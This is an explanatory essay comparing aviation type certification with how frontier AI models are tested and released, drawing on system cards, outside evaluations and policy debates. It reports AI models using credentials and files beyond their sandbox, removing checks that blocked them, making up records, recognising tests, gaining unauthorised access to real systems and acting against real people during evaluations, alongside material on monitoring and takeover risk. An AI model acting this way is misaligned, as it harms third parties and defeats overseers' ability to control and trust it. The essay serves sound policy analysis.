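Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Both are frontier models, among the most capable in existence. Each company starts from thresholds it wrote itself, which are levels of dangerous ability, for instance in biology or hacking, that call for stronger safeguards. It tests the model's abilities and behaviour, lets some outsiders test it too, and publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the safeguards.

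OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, which means helping to develop better AI. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in one test, the model tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. It ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In another evaluation, by the firm Irregular, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved the 15 hardest challenges.

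OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the "High" threshold for self-improvement, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI still released the model. It made the model refuse more requests, which it admits will hinder some legitimate security research, and set up a system called Control Room to monitor the model's internal work and stop it if necessary. OpenAI itself wrote the thresholds, decided that the model had crossed them, and judged its safeguards sufficient.

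SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before its release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. With the production safeguards on, every version had refused all such requests. Outside testing can therefore improve a model in a few weeks if the tester already has a good test for the problem.

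Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released under two names. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Before the release, Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). No regulator has set a rate above which a model may not be released.

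Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it is unclear what score would trigger the company's next biology threshold. By contrast, engineers working on the A380 in 2006 knew what load its wing had to withstand.

Both companies continue to monitor their models' behaviour after release. OpenAI combines this with fixed tests and AI agents that search for faults. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and made up records. OpenAI also accepts that models may recognise a test, which can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are in use. In a statement quoted by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону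 безопасности ИИ* (2026), the company says it wants to know how models will behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". Aircraft makers cannot test every situation either, but they can calculate the risk of failure from an aircraft's components and redundancy, and AI developers have no comparable calculation.

### What METR and the UK institute found

The closest thing in AI to an aircraft's safety assessment is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It bases its argument that risk is low on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company also lists possible flaws in its argument, such as that abilities could change suddenly as models grow. It had its own model, Claude,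 review the assessment, but this was not an independent review.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples it withheld from the public, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

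An argument based on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. Twenty days after the review appeared, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. It published a new assessment of that model, so it was not relying on the old argument alone. But reviewers who need two months to examine a risk report will usually be judging models that the developer has already replaced.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem with Zero Energy, a hacking test that simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In tests from 10 to 13 November, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra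 had also succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not mean that any customer could do the same. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test still supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating, but once a model succeeds every time, the test cannot show how much further its abilities go or how it compares with a stronger model.

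A day later the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily monitors can catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. The study concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. It also finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Monitoring in service is therefore a less dependable second line of defence for AI than for aircraft.

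### The two systems side by side

| | Airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to refuse | The authority must approve the design before it enters service | No general approval before release. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Agreed pass mark | Public standards, normally fixed at the date of application | Thresholds that each developer writes and can revise |
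| Defined use | Flight within stated limits of speed, height, weight and weather | Almost any task on a computer, for almost anyone |
| Stability of the design | Fixed at approval, and later changes need approval too | New versions every few weeks |
| Understanding of failure | Investigators can usually trace a failure to parts, software or people | Researchers can observe bad behaviour but often cannot explain it |
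| Independence of the tester | Government engineers, and company staff acting for them | The developer, and outsiders whom it gives access |
| Incident data | Mandatory reports and independent investigators | Some legal duties to report, but mostly developers' own searches |
| Time available | Five to nine years for a new type | About three weeks for SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |

AI safety institutes lack the power to refuse approval partly because of a political choice. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers. The US government has still held back models by other means. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began the model's release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

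The unstable design is harder to fix by law. OpenAI published four system cards in 75 days: the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were already making small changes to their models almost weekly. Aviation authorities give minor design changes little scrutiny and examine major ones closely. In AI it is not obvious which changes are minor, since SecureBio saw responses to a request go from rare refusal to constant refusal across two variants of what would soon be the same product.

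A company that sets its own safety thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Revising a threshold may well improve it, as researchers learn what matters. But a company can also lower a threshold when a model is about to fail, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened.

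AI developers can keep a written record of nearly everything their models do, which gives them one advantage over airlines in collecting incident data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. They happened during tests of hacking skill, where the models had been told they had no internet access but did. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. It missed the fourth, and found the overlooked records only while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

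A search on that scale would be impossible in aviation. But Anthropic chose what to look for and searched its own records, partly with its own model. When an aircraft crashes, the investigators work for neither the manufacturer nor the agency that approved the plane.

The tester's dependence on the maker is a weakness of both systems. The FAA relies on manufacturers' own engineers for many of its safety findings. SecureBio could test a model with its filters off only because OpenAI supplied one, and METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that only Anthropic could provide. The FAA can, however, refuse a certificate to a company that withholds data. An outside AI tester can publish a complaint about poor access, but may get less access next time. Araujo and colleagues report a related criticism that the government institutes' close relations with industry might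 affect their impartiality.

### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation authorities also have to decide what to do about AI on board. Suppose a company wants to install a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The network's program repeats a few simple operations many times, so a single image may be enough to run every line of it. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Engineers cannot trace any weight to a written requirement, so the tests in DO-178C reveal very little about how the network will behave.

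The FAA set out its approach to AI in a 2024 roadmap. It wants to proceed step by step, begin with uses where a mistake does little harm, and rely on existing aviation rules as far as possible. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can install learned AI exactly as tested, but after some time in service, learning AI no longer quite matches the version that the FAA approved.

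The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail. It classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people, with levels for those that assist a pilot, those that share tasks with one, and those that act largely by themselves. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications, which cover the first two levels. The developer of the runway finder would have to define the conditions in which it will work, such as light, weather and types of runway, and show that the training images represent them properly. The developer would then test the network on images not used in training. A conventional program could compare the network's output with the aircraft's other instruments and hand control back to the pilot if they disagreed.

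SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for developing such systems (ARP6983/ED-324) since 2019. It is meant for models that developers train before installation and then leave unchanged. Volunteer committees can be slow for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the subject. Still, if specialists need more than seven years to agree on how to check a fixed network with one narrow task, a standard for general-purpose models is unlikely to come quickly.

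The European legislators left this work to the aviation authorities. Because aviation is in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk duties into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties also amended the EU's basic aviation safety regulation, extending this requirement to areas the original Act had left out. Aircraft makers have the arrangement that machinery makers obtained in the same law and that other industries wanted. This arrangement makes good sense for aviation, where a specialised authority already approves each design, but is harder to justify for a product that only its maker certifies.

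Aviation authorities have mostly accepted machine learning where its developer can make it behave like other aircraft equipment. They ask for a narrow task, known operating conditions, fixed weights and a more conventional system to catch mistakes. The developer of an AI model that reads X-rays could meet similar demands, but the developer of a general-purpose model could meet hardly any of them without giving up the product's main attraction.

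### What a deadline does when the test is missing

If the FAA already knows how to test a wing, a deadline can make it test the wing sooner. Engineers may skip a step or overlook a bad result, but they know what the work involves. A deadline for reviewing a frontier model may expire before anyone has devised an adequate test, and the reviewers will then have to decide using whatever tests they have.

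Zero Energy shows how easily this could happen. The US order of June 2026 suggests up to 30 days for a voluntary government review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. If reviewers discovered on the first day that a model could beat their hardest test, and a replacement took five months to build, they could not have it ready within either period. They would know that the model was very good at hacking but could not measure how good, and they would also have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were strong enough.

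Aviation regulators can also lack a ready test, as the FAA did when it had to settle how drones would avoid other aircraft. In contrast, SecureBio had a test ready for GPT-6.2 Astra, so three weeks were enough to find a fault and check the correction. Anyone asked to set a deadline should therefore ask which tests the reviewers will use and whether those tests can still distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

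Supporters of deadlines can reply that tests will never exist unless somebody has to produce them by a certain date. The slow progress of the SAE and EUROCAE standard helps their case, as does the history of car exhausts. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, although they did not yet have the technology. The government later gave them extra time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The UK institute also built its harder networks after a model beat an easier one in April 2026, so pressure can produce tests quickly.

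This is a serious argument, but the exhaust case differs in two ways. First, engineers in 1970 did not yet have a cleaner car, but they could already measure tailpipe emissions. AI evaluators often lack the tools to measure what they are evaluating. Second, Congress put the deadline on the carmakers, who could not sell cars that missed the standard. A review deadline for AI applies to the government, and the developer releases the model if the review is late.

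The rule for what happens when the deadline passes therefore matters more than the length of the deadline. A developer has every reason to pay for an adequate test if its model can't be released without one, but it gains from having no test if the model can go on sale once the time runs out. Requiring a test before release has its own risk, since a company that needs a test urgently will favour one that its model can pass. An independent body would have to approve the test, preferably before anyone knows the results.

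The UK institute has set a condition instead of a date for resuming its own work. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work only after making those changes. Developers and their associations would dislike a similarly open-ended pause on releases, with some reason, because an agency could keep adding conditions. A law could limit that by listing the conditions in advance and letting the developer appeal.

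### For and against licensing AI on the aviation model

Licensing would let someone outside the company refuse approval. In November 2026, OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were good enough for a model with a "Critical" rating. It may have been right, but an airliner's manufacturer cannot make the equivalent decision. Licensing would also require the developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate, and could replace that summer's improvised interventions with published criteria and a right of appeal.

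Some experts think the danger is too great to wait for voluntary measures. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they must. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). An aviation-style licence is one of the few legal tools that could enforce such a slowdown, though he does not argue for one in particular.

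Opponents can cite nearly every row of the table. Without an agreed pass mark, a licence depends on the judgement of whoever runs the agency, and both industry and politicians will try to influence that person. Associations would have strong reason to get the agency to accept the tests their largest members already run. Smaller developers might then have to copy procedures that suit a company with thousands of employees. The public might also take a licence as proof of safety when the evidence does not support it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

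Ball rejects a central regulator because he thinks it would adapt too slowly and its politics would go wrong. He would regulate companies instead of models, because companies change less often. Government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several private bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

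Approving the company has a precedent in aviation, but authorities there do it in addition to checking the product. EASA approves a manufacturer's design organisation as well as its designs, and the FAA inspects factories as well as aircraft. Participation is also mandatory, whereas a developer that expected to fail Ball's certification could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. His safeguards would also have to be very good, since certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

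Aviation's history weakens the claim that licensing has to wait for good tests. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, decades before regulators thought of the one-in-a-billion target, and the standards improved as investigators learned why aircraft crashed. The same approach would be more dangerous with AI because a developer can deploy a faulty model to millions of customers at once, whereas the crash of an early airliner could kill a dozen people.

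Several parts of the aviation system do not need a pass mark, however. A government could require developers to report serious incidents, have independent investigators examine them, and keep the power to withdraw a model. It could also oversee testing before release. The incidents that Anthropic and the UK institute reported all took place during tests, so a licence that applied only from release would not have prevented them. Aircraft makers need permission before they fly a prototype, and a comparable rule for the riskiest AI tests could begin by requiring proof that the test computer is disconnected from the internet.
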